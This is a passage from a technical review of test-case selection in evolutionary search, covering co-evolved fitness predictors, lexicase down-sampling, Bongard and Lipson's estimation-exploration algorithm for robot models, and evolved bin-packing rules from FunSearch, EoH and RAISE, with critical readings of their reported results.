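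This makes sense because a formula's full score can show which predictor is better only if the predictors rank that formula differently. If half rank it first and half rank it last, its full score will prove many of them wrong. Robotics researchers have used the same principle to choose physical tests for which competing models predict different results.

### Twelve points out of 200

Šikulová and Sekanina tested their co-evolutionary search on five functions of one variable, F1 to F5. They ran it 50 times on each function, and did the same with the standard search, which scores every formula on all 200 points. A run succeeded if it found a formula within the tolerance on at least 97% of the points. Drahosova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 runs and a 96% target, and added two more conditions.

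| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original experiment, success rate** | | | | | |
| All 200 points | 100% | 100% | 78% | 80% | 24% |
| 12 evolved points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reduction in median time | 2.0× | 2.6× | 5.5× | 2.6× | 5.1× |
| **Repeat experiment, success rate** | | | | | |
| All 200 points | 100% | 100% | 91% | 5% | 27% |
| 12 evolved points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 43% |
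| Evolved points, adaptive number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| 12 random points, fixed for the run | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 3% |

In the original experiment, co-evolution cut the median time by a factor of 2.0 to 5.5 and raised the success rate on the hardest function, F5, from 24% to 100%. In the repeat, it cut median processor time by a factor of about 5 to 39, but with 12 evolved points only 43% of runs solved F5, even though the target was slightly easier. Drahosova and colleagues do not explain the difference. The standard search's success rate on F4 also fell, from 80% to 5%, so something else in the set-up probably changed.

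Tuning may have contributed to the perfect original results. Šikulová and Sekanina made over 100,000 runs to choose the settings, about 200 times as many as in the final comparison. They apparently tuned on the same five functions that they used to report the method's success. The speed-up figures don't include the tuning runs.

The original clock times are hard to interpret. On F1, the standard search took 35 seconds to score formulas on 2.7 million points, but on F5 it took only 105 seconds for 3.3 billion. The number of points scored is a better measure of computation, and co-evolution reduced it by a factor of 5 to 22. These medians presumably cover only successful runs, since the standard search solved F5 just 12 times in 50. If so, they understate the advantage on F5 because they leave out the standard search's failed runs.

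The condition with random points shows that 12 points chosen once are not enough for the harder functions, but not that the points had to evolve. A search that drew 12 new random points every hundred generations would have tested whether they did, but neither study included one.

Drahosova and colleagues wanted to avoid having to find the right subset size by trial and error. Their method starts with five points. It adjusts the number whenever the best predicted score improves, or after 5,000 generations without an adjustment. The search computes the full score of the current best formula and applies the first of these rules that fits:

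- If the predicted score is more than 2.7 times the full score, it makes the subset 20% larger.
- If the full score has barely changed, it makes the subset 10% smaller, which may help the search to leave a local optimum.
- If the full score is falling, it makes the subset 4% smaller.
- If the full score is rising slowly, it makes the subset 7% larger. If it is rising fast, the size stays the same.

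The top rule is a lenient check for overfitting to the subset. A formula with a perfect predicted score triggers it only if its full score is below 37%.

With these rules, all 100 runs solved F5 and 94 solved F4. The average size settled at a different value for each function, regardless of where it started. The method still needs some tuning, because the researchers set the numbers in these rules by experiment and changed the first rule for their second task, designing image filters.

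### An accurate predictor can still overfit

A predictor's target is the score on the full training data, which is itself only an estimate of true performance. If $f(c)$ is true performance, the gap between it and the predicted score has two parts:

$$P_S(c)-f(c)=\underbrace{P_S(c)-F(c)}_{\text{predictor error}}+\underbrace{F(c)-f(c)}_{\text{overfitting to the full data}}.$$

Evolving the predictors reduces only the predictor error. Suppose a long formula passes all 200 noisy training points but only 60% of new ones, while a simpler formula passes 90% of both. A perfect predictor gives the long formula 1.0 and the simpler one 0.9, so the search keeps the long one, as a search on the full data would.

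The success rates on F1 to F5 can't reveal this problem, because a run counted as successful if its formula fitted the training points. Those points also came from formulas without noise and lay close together, so there was little opportunity for overfitting. The results are good evidence that co-evolution finds a fitting formula sooner, but they provide almost no evidence about noisy data or values of $x$ outside the training range.

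The image filters give some evidence on unseen cases. Drahosova and colleagues evolved filters that remove noise from a picture, using a single training image of 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel was a test case, and a predictor was a small selection of pixels. They ran the finished salt-and-pepper noise filters on 12 other images with the same kind of noise. Filters from the co-evolutionary searches took less time to evolve and did about as well on these images as filters scored on every pixel of the training image.

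The time saved depended on the task. For light salt-and-pepper noise, a fixed-size predictor with 5% of the pixels was 6.4 times faster than the standard search, and the adaptive method was 2.4 times faster. For edge detection, the adaptive method was 10.6 times faster, and the best fixed size was 6.4 times faster. The best fixed size varied from 1% to 20% of the pixels.

Imperfect prediction may sometimes help, because a formula has less chance to adapt to individual points when the subset keeps changing. Schmidt and Lipson report that predictors reduced bloat, the growth of formulas without matching improvement. Shorter formulas often generalize better, but whether they do has to be measured on held-out points.

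### Random and informed samples

The simplest alternative to an evolved subset is a new random one. Dolin, Bennett and Rieffel (2002) compared the two in *Co-evolving an effective fitness sample*, using two ways of co-evolving and sampling the test cases on three symbolic regression problems and a robot control problem. On every problem, at least one of the co-evolutionary methods beat random sampling on cases outside the training set, with substantially fewer evaluations.

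This is evidence that the speed comparisons lack, but co-evolution had two chances to win on each problem because two of the three methods used it. If all three methods were equally good, one or the other of those two would come first on every one of the four problems about 20% of the time. Which of the two did better also varied by problem, so a user wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

Much of the later work on sampling uses lexicase selection, which does not use average scores. To choose a parent, the search puts the test cases in random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first case, then only those that do best on the next, and so on until one is left. Exact ties are rare when scores are numerical errors, so in that setting it also keeps candidates close to the best.

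*A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection* (Geiger, Schweim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five candidates. The candidate with errors of 2, 5, 5 and 1 on four cases has the worst average error, but lexicase selection chooses it a quarter of the time because it is best on the last case. A candidate with errors of 0, 1, 3 and 3 has a much better average but is never chosen, because some other candidate matches or beats it on every case.

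Down-sampled lexicase selection draws a new random subset of cases each generation. With a tenth of the cases, it can run ten times as many generations for the same number of evaluations. According to the survey, studies attribute its better results to trying more candidates rather than to better generalization. The survey also cites work in which random sampling reduced overfitting and bloat, so the effect may depend on the task. Many programming benchmarks have exact answers, whereas regression data often contain noise that a formula can fit.

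Random samples can miss rare but important cases for many generations and include several cases that test the same thing. Boldi, Briesch and colleagues (2023) address this in *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*. Their method runs a few candidates on all the cases and picks cases that different candidates pass. In their example, six candidates face five cases:

| Case | Candidates that pass |
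|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 5 |

The distance between two cases is the number of candidates that pass one and fail the other. Suppose the sample starts with case 1. The method adds case 3, which is farthest away at a distance of 5. It then adds case 2, because that case is the farthest from its nearest neighbor in the sample. It leaves out case 5, which duplicates case 1, and case 4, which differs from case 2 by only one candidate. Choosing cases as a set avoids the duplicates that counting distinctions alone would include.

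Boldi and colleagues tested the method on eight programming problems with two different systems. Each problem had 200 training cases and 1,000 unseen ones, and a run succeeded only if its program passed all of them. With one system, PushGP, some version of informed sampling had the highest success rate on six problems, and the advantage was statistically significant on three of these. On a problem called Count Odds, random sampling did about as well as using every case, while the versions of informed sampling that use less computation succeeded in nearly every run.

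The other system showed a significant gain on only one problem. Informed sampling also had more chances to get the best result, because it had four versions for every version of random sampling. Random sampling did better on one PushGP problem, Small or Large. Informed sampling fitted the training cases just as well on that problem, but its programs failed more often on unseen cases.

Results on symbolic regression are more mixed. In *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP*, Geiger, Sobania and Rothlauf (2024) compared sampling methods on regression problems. Informed sampling improved on the usual form of selection by average score, but it did worse than random sampling on some real data.

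*ROIDS* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2026) traces this to outliers. A corrupted data point produces errors unlike those on any other point, so informed sampling treats it as highly informative. In one run, almost every subset included the same outlier. The paper's remedy is to remove the 5% of points with the highest average error before choosing the sample. The table gives median squared errors on unseen points over 100 runs, with a tenth of the training points used in each generation.

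| Data | Random | Informed | Informed, without likely outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman 2 (artificial), clean | 98.9 | 51.3 | 78.7 |
| Friedman 2, 5% of points corrupted | 209.6 | 994.8 | 261.8 |
| Building energy use | 1.71 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Yacht resistance | 1.05 | 2.01 | 1.55 |

Informed sampling beat random sampling on three of the six real data sets and lost on the other three. The remedy had the best average rank, but its advantage over informed sampling was significant on only two data sets. In the artificial tests, the share of points it removed exactly matched the share that the researchers had corrupted. A user wouldn't normally know how many points are corrupted, but performance on the real data changed little when the share removed varied between 2.5% and 10%.

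A subset evolved to predict the pass rate should be less vulnerable to outliers. If 5% of the data are corrupted, a good formula passes about 95% of the points. It would pass only 75% of a 12-point subset with three outliers, so selection would favor a subset with fewer outliers. But if the full score is the average squared error, a few outliers can dominate it, and a subset that predicts it accurately has to reproduce their influence.

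### When evolving the subset is worth its cost

In Šikulová and Sekanina's search, scoring 12 formulas on 12 points takes 144 evaluations per generation. Their reported totals come to about 199 per generation, so maintaining the trainers and predictors added roughly 38%. Random resampling doesn't need these extra evaluations, so evolving the subset saves evaluations overall only if it reduces the number of generations by more than about 28%.

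The repeat experiment provides a partial check by comparing the evolved subset with random points that stayed fixed during each run. On F1, the evolved subset needed 24% fewer generations but more processor time. On the harder functions, F2 and F3, it needed 47% and 88% fewer generations, respectively, and less processor time. New random points in each generation would be a stronger baseline and might close much of the gap.

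Some of the extra computation is avoidable. Computing a trainer's full score means running it on every point, so a program that stores those results can look them up to grade any new subset. Informed sampling adds even less computation. Boldi and colleagues used samples of 5% of the cases and ran 1% of the parents on all cases every ten generations. Their budget then allowed 5,888 generations, compared with 6,000 for random sampling. That 2% loss is easy to make up if the data are clean and the important cases are rare.

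For most problems, it makes sense to try random resampling first and compare the final candidates on held-out cases. Evolved predictors are easiest to justify when each full score takes a lot of time or effort to obtain. Schmidt and Lipson (2006) tried an extreme example in *Co-evolving Fitness Predictors for Accelerating and Reducing Evaluations*, where the candidates were pen-stroke drawings and a human user scored them.

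## Robots and hidden systems: tests chosen because models disagree

Evolving a robot controller takes thousands of trials, which are impractical to run on a real robot, so researchers usually run them in a simulator. The simulator then acts as the scoring program, and a controller can exploit any error in it. For example, a gait may depend on a foot that grips better in the simulator than on a real floor. Selection keeps that gait because it scores well, but the real robot falls over. Roboticists call this failure the reality gap, and more simulated trials don't reveal it.

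Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, describe evolving a controller for a four-legged robot in a simulator for 30 generations, then moving it to a robot that had lost one of its lower legs. The distance walked fell sharply, and about 3,000 more trials on the damaged robot recovered only about 70% of the original performance.

That damaged robot was itself a simulation, so the extra trials were easy to run. When Mahdavi and Bentley let a physical robot relearn to move after damage, it needed 400 trials and nearly seven hours to recover 72% of its function. A planetary rover couldn't safely experiment for that long. "It may damage itself further or fall off a cliff," Bongard told Scientific American.

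Some researchers add noise to the simulated sensors, which makes controllers more tolerant of the simulator's errors but doesn't correct them. Bongard and Lipson instead correct the simulator, using a few real trials chosen to be as informative as possible.

### Two populations and one real system

They call their method the estimation-exploration algorithm. Its candidates are models of the real system, and its test cases are trials, such as a set of motor commands. It works as follows:

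1. Run a random trial on the real system and record the result.
2. Evolve the models. A model scores well if it reproduces the results of all the real trials so far. Keep several good models that differ from one another.
3. Evolve the trials. Run each proposed trial on the good models only. It scores well if their predictions diverge.
4. Run the winning trial on the real system, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

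Step 3 can go through thousands of proposed trials without touching the real system, which then runs only the winner.

Suppose the real trials $x_1,\dots,x_n$ gave the results $y_1,\dots,y_n$. A model $m$ that predicts $m(x)$ for trial $x$ has the error

$$E(m)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-m(x_i)|.$$

If the results are yes or no, and a share $p(x)$ of the good models predict yes, the score of a proposed trial is

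$$D(x)=1-|2p(x)-1|.$$

This disagreement score is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they split evenly. For numerical results, the variance of the predictions measures disagreement. Either score is useless if the models are near-copies, so Bongard and Lipson sometimes evolve them in separate groups that can't interbreed.

### Three models and two trials

Suppose a damaged robot leans to one side, and three models explain this equally well. Model A has a weak motor, model B a shortened leg and model C a loose joint. The tilt sensor is accurate to within 2 degrees. The table shows the tilt each model predicts for two possible trials.

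| | Crouch | Lift the right front leg |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5° | 2° |
| Model B | 5° | 10° |
| Model C | 6° | 18° |
| Variance of the predictions | 0.2 | 42.7 |

If the robot crouches and tilts by 5 degrees, the result rules out none of the three models. If it tilts by 12 degrees instead, all three are wrong by nearly the same amount, so the result hardly helps to rank them. Lifting the leg is a more useful test because the predictions are 8 degrees apart. Any reading will be within 2 degrees of at most one prediction, which rules out at least two models. A reading of 11 degrees would leave only model B.

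The same reasoning works for yes/no results. If exactly one of many equally plausible models is right, and a share $p$ of them predict yes, the trial rules out an expected share of

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

A trial that splits the models evenly rules out half of them, while a 95-to-5 split rules out 9.5% on average. The average share ruled out is proportional to the number of pairs of models that the trial separates, which was the measure of informativeness in the majority task. In that task, the search had to run a test to find out which candidates it separated. Here, the models' predictions show which models a trial would separate before anyone runs the real trial.

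### What the experiments compared

Several experiments used the algorithm, but they didn't all reward trials for disagreement, and most of the "real" systems were simulated.

| Hidden system | Target | Reward for a trial | Did chosen trials beat random ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Simulated | Disagreement | On 21 of 30 targets |
| Gene networks | Simulated | Intermediate outputs | Only on large, dense networks |
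| Robot with unknown masses and sensor delays | Simulated | Distance walked | Not compared |
| Damaged robot | Simulated | Distance walked | Not compared |
| Body plan of a four-legged robot | Physical | Disagreement | Yes |
| Equations of motion | Simulated | Disagreement | Yes, with the hardest trials set aside |

### Finite automata

A finite automaton reads a string of symbols, moves from state to state as it does so, and answers yes or no depending on its final state. Bongard and Lipson generated 30 random automata with ten states each and tried to reconstruct them from their answers to ten-digit strings of 0s and 1s. There are only 1,024 such strings, so they could measure every model's performance exactly.

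They compared three methods, with 40 runs of each per target. One scored models on all 1,024 strings from the start. The other two added one string at a time, one choosing at random and the other by disagreement between the best models from two separate groups. On 21 of the 30 targets, the disagreement method found a perfect model with significantly fewer strings than either alternative. On the other nine, there was no significant difference. The disagreement method typically needed about 200 strings.

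On 14 targets, choosing tests by disagreement also took significantly less computation than testing on every string. As with Hillis's sorting networks, testing on every input rules out overfitting, but the search can still be slow or get stuck.

Random strings are poor tests when an automaton rarely gives one of its two answers. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata*, mention a standard benchmark that accepts only 2.4% of strings, so collecting 100 accepted strings would take about 4,167 random ones. Choosing strings on which two models disagree finds accepted strings sooner, because one of the models is predicting the rare answer. That prediction is right more often as the models improve.

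The same study used 3,720 random automata with 4 to 32 states. Strings chosen by disagreement gave better models than random strings did. On the largest automata, the method was about as accurate as a leading non-evolutionary algorithm that learned from random strings.

Its advantage over that algorithm was larger on automata that accept few strings. For one with eight states that accepts about 10% of strings, both methods learned from 204 strings. The models learned from tests chosen by disagreement were right on 93% of unseen strings, compared with 62% for the other algorithm. However, a model that rejects every string would be right about 90% of the time, so 93% is a much smaller achievement than it appears next to 62%.

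Although these experiments support choosing test strings on which the models disagree, they also provide little evidence about whether those strings had to evolve. With only two models, every string scores either 0 or 1, so evolution has no partial successes to build on. Drawing random strings until the two models disagreed might have worked just as well.

Query by committee, a method from 1992, already used disagreement among models to choose queries. Bongard and Lipson added a way to produce the differing models and the tests, which matters more when the possible tests are too varied to list.

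### Gene networks and simulated robots

Biologists often study how genes regulate one another by disabling a gene and observing the effects, which in mice can mean raising one or more generations. Bongard and Lipson (2004), in *Automating Genetic Network Inference with Minimal Physical Experimentation Using Coevolution*, tried to learn the same connections by changing only the starting concentrations of the genes' products. In their simulated networks, the concentration $g_j$ changes to

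$$g_j'=\min\Big(\max\Big(0,\;g_j+\sum_i r_{ij}g_i\Big),\,1\Big),$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the effect of gene $i$ on gene $j$. The search has to find all the $r_{ij}$.

Concentrations can't go below 0 or above 1, so sums of 1.0 and 1.8 both appear as 1 in the experiment. The search therefore rewarded trials for producing intermediate values in the best model so far, and did not use disagreement between models.

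The larger experiment, by Bongard and Lipson, used 80 networks of 5 or 10 genes. Chosen trials beat random ones only on 10-gene networks in which every gene affected every other. Large, dense networks hit the limits more often, so random trials revealed less about them.

On every type of network, a standard search given 100 random trials at the start did worse than searches given 55 or 56 trials one at a time. Bongard and Lipson attribute this to each new trial changing the models' scores, which helps the search escape poor solutions. But the one-at-a-time searches also refilled their populations with random models every round, which could have had the same effect.

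In the robot experiments, each trial was a complete controller, and the search rewarded it for making the robot walk far in the current best simulator. Bongard and Lipson expected different gaits to reveal enough about the robot without an explicit reward for disagreement between models.

One target robot differed from the simulator in the masses of its nine body parts and the delays of its eight sensors. Averaged over 50 runs, the first controller walked only half as far on the target as in the simulator. After about five trials on the target, the difference in distance was no longer significant. The simulator didn't have to be right about everything, since the search estimated most of the delays well but many of the masses badly. With 20 trials on the target, controllers walked about as far as those from a search that ran 600 trials directly on it.

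In the second experiment, the algorithm had ten trials to diagnose and compensate for each of 13 kinds of damage or change in the environment. In ten of the 13 cases, the robot walked significantly farther on the tenth trial than on the first. A robot that had lost a lower leg walked only half as far after about 1,500 direct trials as it did after ten trials with the algorithm.

These results show that correcting a simulator can save many trials on the target. Neither experiment had a version with randomly chosen trials, so we can't tell whether the algorithm chose good ones.

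### A physical robot

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities*, first tried the modeling half of the algorithm on a physical robot. The robot held random poses while they recorded its tilt, its body height and which feet touched the ground. The search had to infer 12 features describing how the robot's four legs were attached. After nine poses, only one run in ten had all 12 right.

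They then programmed the robot to choose its own movements and to make as few as possible, as Scientific American describes. This time the comparison included random movements, with 30 runs per method and 16 movements per run. Choosing movements on which the models disagreed recovered the correct body plan more often and gave better estimates of the damage after part of a leg had been removed. Updating the models after every random movement was no better than modeling once at the end, so the choice of movements seems to have made the difference here.

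The robot could then evolve a walk in its model and carry it out, although the real distances differed somewhat from the predicted ones. Runs whose models still disagreed at the end tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.43. A robot can therefore use disagreement between its models as a rough guide to their true error, which it can't measure.

### When the best trial is too hard

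Choosing the trials on which models disagree most can also select trials that no model can yet predict well. Suppose that lifting the leg makes the robot in the earlier example fall over, and the sensor reads 90 degrees. The three models' predictions are off by 88, 80 and 72 degrees. Model C now has the best score, but only because its prediction was the most extreme. If the data contain many such trials, every model does badly and the search disengages.

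In *Co-evolutionary Variance Can Guide Physical Testing in Evolutionary System Identification*, Zykov, Bongard and Lipson fitted linear equations to a complicated simulated system. In ten runs that always picked the trial on which the models disagreed most, the models' measured error rose sharply while their true error hardly changed.

To test the effect directly, they also trained 300 models on one trial, then continued the training from that same starting point with each of 500 random trials in turn. Trials that caused more disagreement among the models tended to leave the best model with a larger true error. A trial that is very good at ruling out models may therefore be bad for evolving better ones.

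Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *'Managed Challenge' Alleviates Disengagement in Co-evolutionary System Identification*, propose a remedy. Managed challenge means keeping the tests at a difficulty from which the models can learn. Their version uses a "test bank":

- If the best model's error is still above a threshold $\varepsilon$ after a round of evolution, the newest trial and its result go into the bank and stop counting toward the models' scores.
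- The search checks the bank after each round. A stored trial returns to the data once the best model's error with that trial included is below $2\varepsilon$.
- A returning trial takes the place of a new one, so the real system has to run fewer trials.

They tested the bank on a simulated system whose two variables change at the rates

$$x'=y+y^2,\qquad y'=-x+\tfrac15y-xy+\tfrac65y^2.$$

In each trial, the search chose starting values for $x$ and $y$ and followed the system for two seconds. It chose trials either at random or by disagreement between models, and each method ran 60 times with the bank and 60 times without it. Bongard and Lipson then measured true performance on 1,000 unseen starting points.

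When the search knew the constants and had to find the form of the equations, using disagreement and the bank together gave significantly better models than the other three combinations. In one run, it recovered the equations exactly. When the search knew the form and had to find five constants, the same combination did best on average, but its results overlapped with those of disagreement alone. These averages leave out models whose errors grew toward infinity, which would make any method that produced many of them look better than it was.

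If the threshold is too low, nearly every trial goes into the bank and the models learn very little. Bongard and Lipson had no systematic way to choose the threshold. They used 0.1 for finding constants and 1 for finding equations.

Zykov and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to restore the models from before the difficult trial and then look for a trial that causes less disagreement. They demonstrate it on a simulated double pendulum. They also compared random trials, trials chosen for maximum disagreement, and a search that adjusted its effort to find hard trials. The three methods differed only slightly in the number of trials they needed on the equations above.

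### What the real system adds

The real system fixes the correct result of every trial, whereas in a purely internal contest candidates and tests determine each other's scores. To score well, a model must reproduce earlier results as well as those of the current tests. This removes the usual cause of cycling, as long as the system doesn't change and the old results stay in the data. The test bank relaxes the second condition, because trials stored in it don't count toward a model's score.

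Choosing tests this way also counteracts overfitting. Two models that fit the recorded trials in different ways will usually make different predictions for some other trial, and the search favors such trials. It does not favor trials on which all the models agree, even if they are all wrong.

That is a serious weakness when no model in the population is close to the truth. Suppose the real system follows $y=x^2$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, but every model is a straight line. Two different lines always differ most at one end of the range, so after the first random trial, every trial chosen by disagreement will be at $x=-1$ or $x=1$. As these trials accumulate, the models converge on the line $y=1$, which is correct only at the two ends. Its mean squared error over the whole range is $8/15$, six times that of the best line, $y=1/3$. Random trials would have led to a line close to the best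 one.

Bongard and Lipson treat two events as signs of failure. If no model fits all the data, the search may be unable to represent the real system, or the system may behave inconsistently. If no trial makes the models disagree, some part of the system may be impossible to observe with the available trials. A test bank can hide the first sign by setting aside results that no model can explain, so a trial that never leaves the bank is worth examining.

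An imperfect model may still be useful. The damage experiment included 13 situations, three of which no model in the search could describe exactly. In one of those three, the robot nevertheless walked significantly farther by the tenth trial.

Bongard and Lipson recommend checking the final model on an unseen trial and, if it fails, adding that trial to the data and resuming the search. These trials should come from normal use, not be chosen because the models disagree about them. In the straight-line example, all the models would predict that $y$ is about 1 at $x=0$, but a single trial there would show that it is 0.

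## Bin packing heuristics: searching for the instances that break them

A robot can only run trials it can physically carry out, whereas a program searching for packing rules can generate any list of items as a test case. It can look for the lists that a rule handles worst, but then it needs a way to ignore lists that nobody would ever have to pack.

### Packing items as they arrive

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time. A program has to put each item into a bin before seeing the next one, and can't move it later. All bins have the same capacity $C$, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. A list of items and a capacity form one instance of the problem, which serves as one test case.

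If items of sizes $a_1,\dots,a_n$ filled every bin perfectly, they would need $L$ bins. A rule that uses $B$ bins has the waste ratio

$$\frac{B-L}{L},\qquad L=\left\lceil \frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\right\rceil .$$

A packing rule is usually a short function that scores the bins for each arriving item, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. The standard hand-written rule, best-fit, picks the bin that would have the least space left. It opens a new bin only if the item doesn't fit in any open bin.

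Best-fit can waste space. Suppose the bin capacity is 150, items have sizes from 20 to 100, and an item of size 60 arrives when one open bin has 75 units left. Best-fit puts the item there and leaves a gap of 15, which is too small for any later item. Opening a new bin would keep the 75 units free for a better fit, such as an item of size 72. This is better if many more items are coming but worse if the list is about to end.

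FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in December 2023, evolves the scoring function in the same kind of loop as AlphaEvolve and rates each version by its waste on a fixed set of instances. It evolved one rule on 20 instances of 120 items each, with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. It evolved another on just five instances of 5,000 items each, with sizes from a Weibull distribution, a single-peaked distribution that here puts most sizes between 20 and 65. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a 2024 successor that evolves a description of each rule in words alongside the code, used the same five instances.

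### Where the evolved rules win and lose

Both systems produced rules that reportedly beat best-fit, but the test instances were much like the training ones. EoH's test set had 30 instances, all from one Weibull distribution. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five evolved rules and five hand-written ones on 6,064 instances from 12 public collections. It ranked the rules by the average percentage of extra bins, added up over the collections.

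| Rule | Source | Result on the 12 collections |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fit | Hand-written | First overall, best or equal best on ten |
| FunSearch, first uniform rule | 20 uniform instances | Second overall, never the outright winner |
| EoH, code-only version | Weibull instances | Fourth overall, best on the Weibull collection |
| FunSearch, second uniform rule | 20 uniform instances | Eighth overall, best on one collection |
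| FunSearch, Weibull rule | Weibull instances | Worst on every collection |

FunSearch's Weibull rule came last even on the Weibull collection, whose distribution has different parameters from FunSearch's. It matched or beat all the other rules on only one instance in the benchmark. EoH's main rule also did worse on the Weibull collection than the code-only version, although it had done better on EoH's own 30 instances.

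Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why these rules win on the distributions they came from. FunSearch's first uniform rule has eleven conditions but behaves simply. If the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, the rule picks the tightest fit. Otherwise it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, opening a new one if necessary. It never leaves a gap between those two sizes, because almost no later item could fill it.

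This strategy depends on having few small items, since those could fill the gaps that the rule avoids, and enough items overall to fill the bins that it keeps open. On 1,000 instances of 500 items, the rule used 2.0% fewer bins than best-fit, but on instances with fewer than 90 items it used more. Several collections in the broad benchmark have only 100 to 200 items per instance, so some of the evolved rules' losses there may come from short lists rather than unfamiliar item sizes.

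The Weibull rule is harder to read because it subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to compare its choices item by item with those of a simpler rule. They found that it avoids gaps of up to about 20 units, although that number isn't in its code.

They then wrote a rule with two thresholds, $a$ and $b$. It puts an item in the tightest-fitting bin if that would leave a gap of at most $a$, and otherwise uses only bins that would have more than $b$ left. With $a=5$ and $b=24$, it used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on uniform sizes. On Weibull sizes, a version with $a=1$ and $b=21$ used 0.12% fewer than FunSearch's rule, 0.15% fewer than EoH's and 3.39% fewer than best-fit. Finding the thresholds took minutes on a laptop. But the thresholds have to suit the distribution, so a fixed pair generalizes no better than the evolved rules.

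The FunSearch and EoH rules fail because of distribution shift, not because they evolved on too few instances. They still beat best-fit by more than 3% on 1,000 new instances from the Weibull distribution that they evolved on. Five instances were therefore enough to measure performance on that distribution, probably because they contain 25,000 items between them.

### Adding hard instances within a limit

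*RAISE* adds instances of other kinds during the search. Its stated goal is a minimax objective, which means finding the rule $h$ whose worst result is as good as possible:

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{s\in N_\varepsilon}\ w(h,s).$$

Here $w(h,s)$ is the waste ratio of rule $h$ on instance $s$. The search starts from five original Weibull instances with 5,000 items and capacity 200, and the set $N_\varepsilon$ contains every instance within a distance $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them. For instances described by vectors of $m$ numbers, the distance is the average difference between matching entries:

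$$d(s,s')=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}|s_j-s'_j|.$$

The limit is there because the worst instances can be useless for comparing rules. If all 5,000 items have size 101 and the capacity is 200, no two items fit in the same bin. Every rule uses 5,000 bins, while $L$ is 2,525, so the waste ratio is 98%. An unrestricted search for high waste would favor this instance.

The experiments used four limits, from 0.001 to 0.010. Suppose the vector lists the share of items with each of the 200 possible sizes. Changing the size of a fraction $q$ of the items then moves an instance by at most $2q/200$. Under a limit of 0.001, 10% of the items can change size. This rises to 20% at 0.002, 50% at 0.005 and 100% at 0.010, so the largest limit has no effect.

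The search alternates between rules and instances:

1. For five generations, a language model writes new rules. The search scores them on the current instances and keeps the best ten.
2. A small evolutionary search, which makes no language-model calls, then looks for instances on which the best rule wastes the most space. It builds each trial instance from 18 numbers. Nine of them mix basic shapes, such as mostly small items or two separate peaks, eight adjust those shapes, and one changes the length of the list by up to 10%.
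3. If a trial distribution $p$ is too far from the nearest original $b$, the search moves it back along a straight line to the edge of the allowed region, at $b+\frac{\varepsilon}{d(p,b)}(p-b)$.
4. After four generations of eight trial instances, the search adds the worst one to the set and scores all ten rules again.

Instances never leave the set, so it also works as an archive and guards against cycling.

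To keep selection stable, the search ranks rules by their average score, which can favor a different rule from the worst score:

| | Waste on four ordinary instances | Waste on one hard instance | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1% each | 9% | 2.6% | 9% |
| Rule B | 3% each | 4% | 3.2% | 4% |

B is better under the minimax objective, but A has the better average. If A becomes the best current rule, the next search for bad instances will probably find another like the fifth. Adding one with the same results raises A's average to 3.7% and B's to 3.3%, which makes B better on average too. Averaging therefore moves toward the worst case only where hard instances accumulate, which requires the search to keep finding them.

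### Waste on five unseen distributions

The table gives waste ratios for 5,000 items and a bin capacity of 200. None of the five test distributions is Weibull. EoH-S (2026) is a version of EoH that evolves a set of complementary rules on 128 varied but fixed instances, but the table includes only its best single rule.

| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
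| EoH, five fixed instances | 5.18% | 6.31% | 1.32% | 5.30% | 5.77% | 4.78% |
| Best-fit | 1.72% | 2.80% | 1.91% | 0.30% | 3.01% | 1.95% |
| EoH-S, 128 fixed instances | 2.32% | 3.01% | 1.33% | 0.44% | 2.04% | 1.83% |
| Hard instances added, ε = 0.001 | 3.81% | 4.23% | 0.82% | 3.44% | 2.00% | 2.86% |
| Hard instances added, ε = 0.002 | 1.95% | 2.91% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 1.92% | 1.67% |
| Hard instances added, ε = 0.005 | 2.79% | 3.40% | 1.01% | 0.27% | 2.64% | 2.02% |
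| Hard instances added, ε = 0.010 | 1.67% | 2.76% | 2.06% | 0.35% | 2.80% | 1.93% |

The best limit, 0.002, gives an average of 1.67%, against 4.78% for EoH, but it saves only five or six bins in every 2,000 compared with best-fit. Best-fit still does better on three of the five distributions (uniform, normal and exponential). The evolved rule is ahead on average because it does much better on the other two. On lists of 1,000 items, best-fit also has the lower average at capacities 100, 200 and 400, and the higher average only at 300.

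EoH's rule beats best-fit on lognormal sizes, so its training carried over to one new distribution. The two-condition explanation fits this result. About 6% of the lognormal items are smaller than 20, similar to the 8% in FunSearch's Weibull distribution, whereas the exponential distribution has 27%. Small items are also rare in the normal and triangular distributions, but EoH's rule does badly there, perhaps because typical items are about twice as large as the Weibull ones.

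The way ε was chosen weakens the main bin packing result. *RAISE* compares four values of ε on these same test distributions, describes no separate validation set, and reports the result for the best value, 0.002, as its main one. If the results for the three larger values differ only by chance, their average of 1.87% is a fairer estimate, which puts the method between EoH-S and best-fit. A user who picked 0.001 would have done much worse than best-fit.

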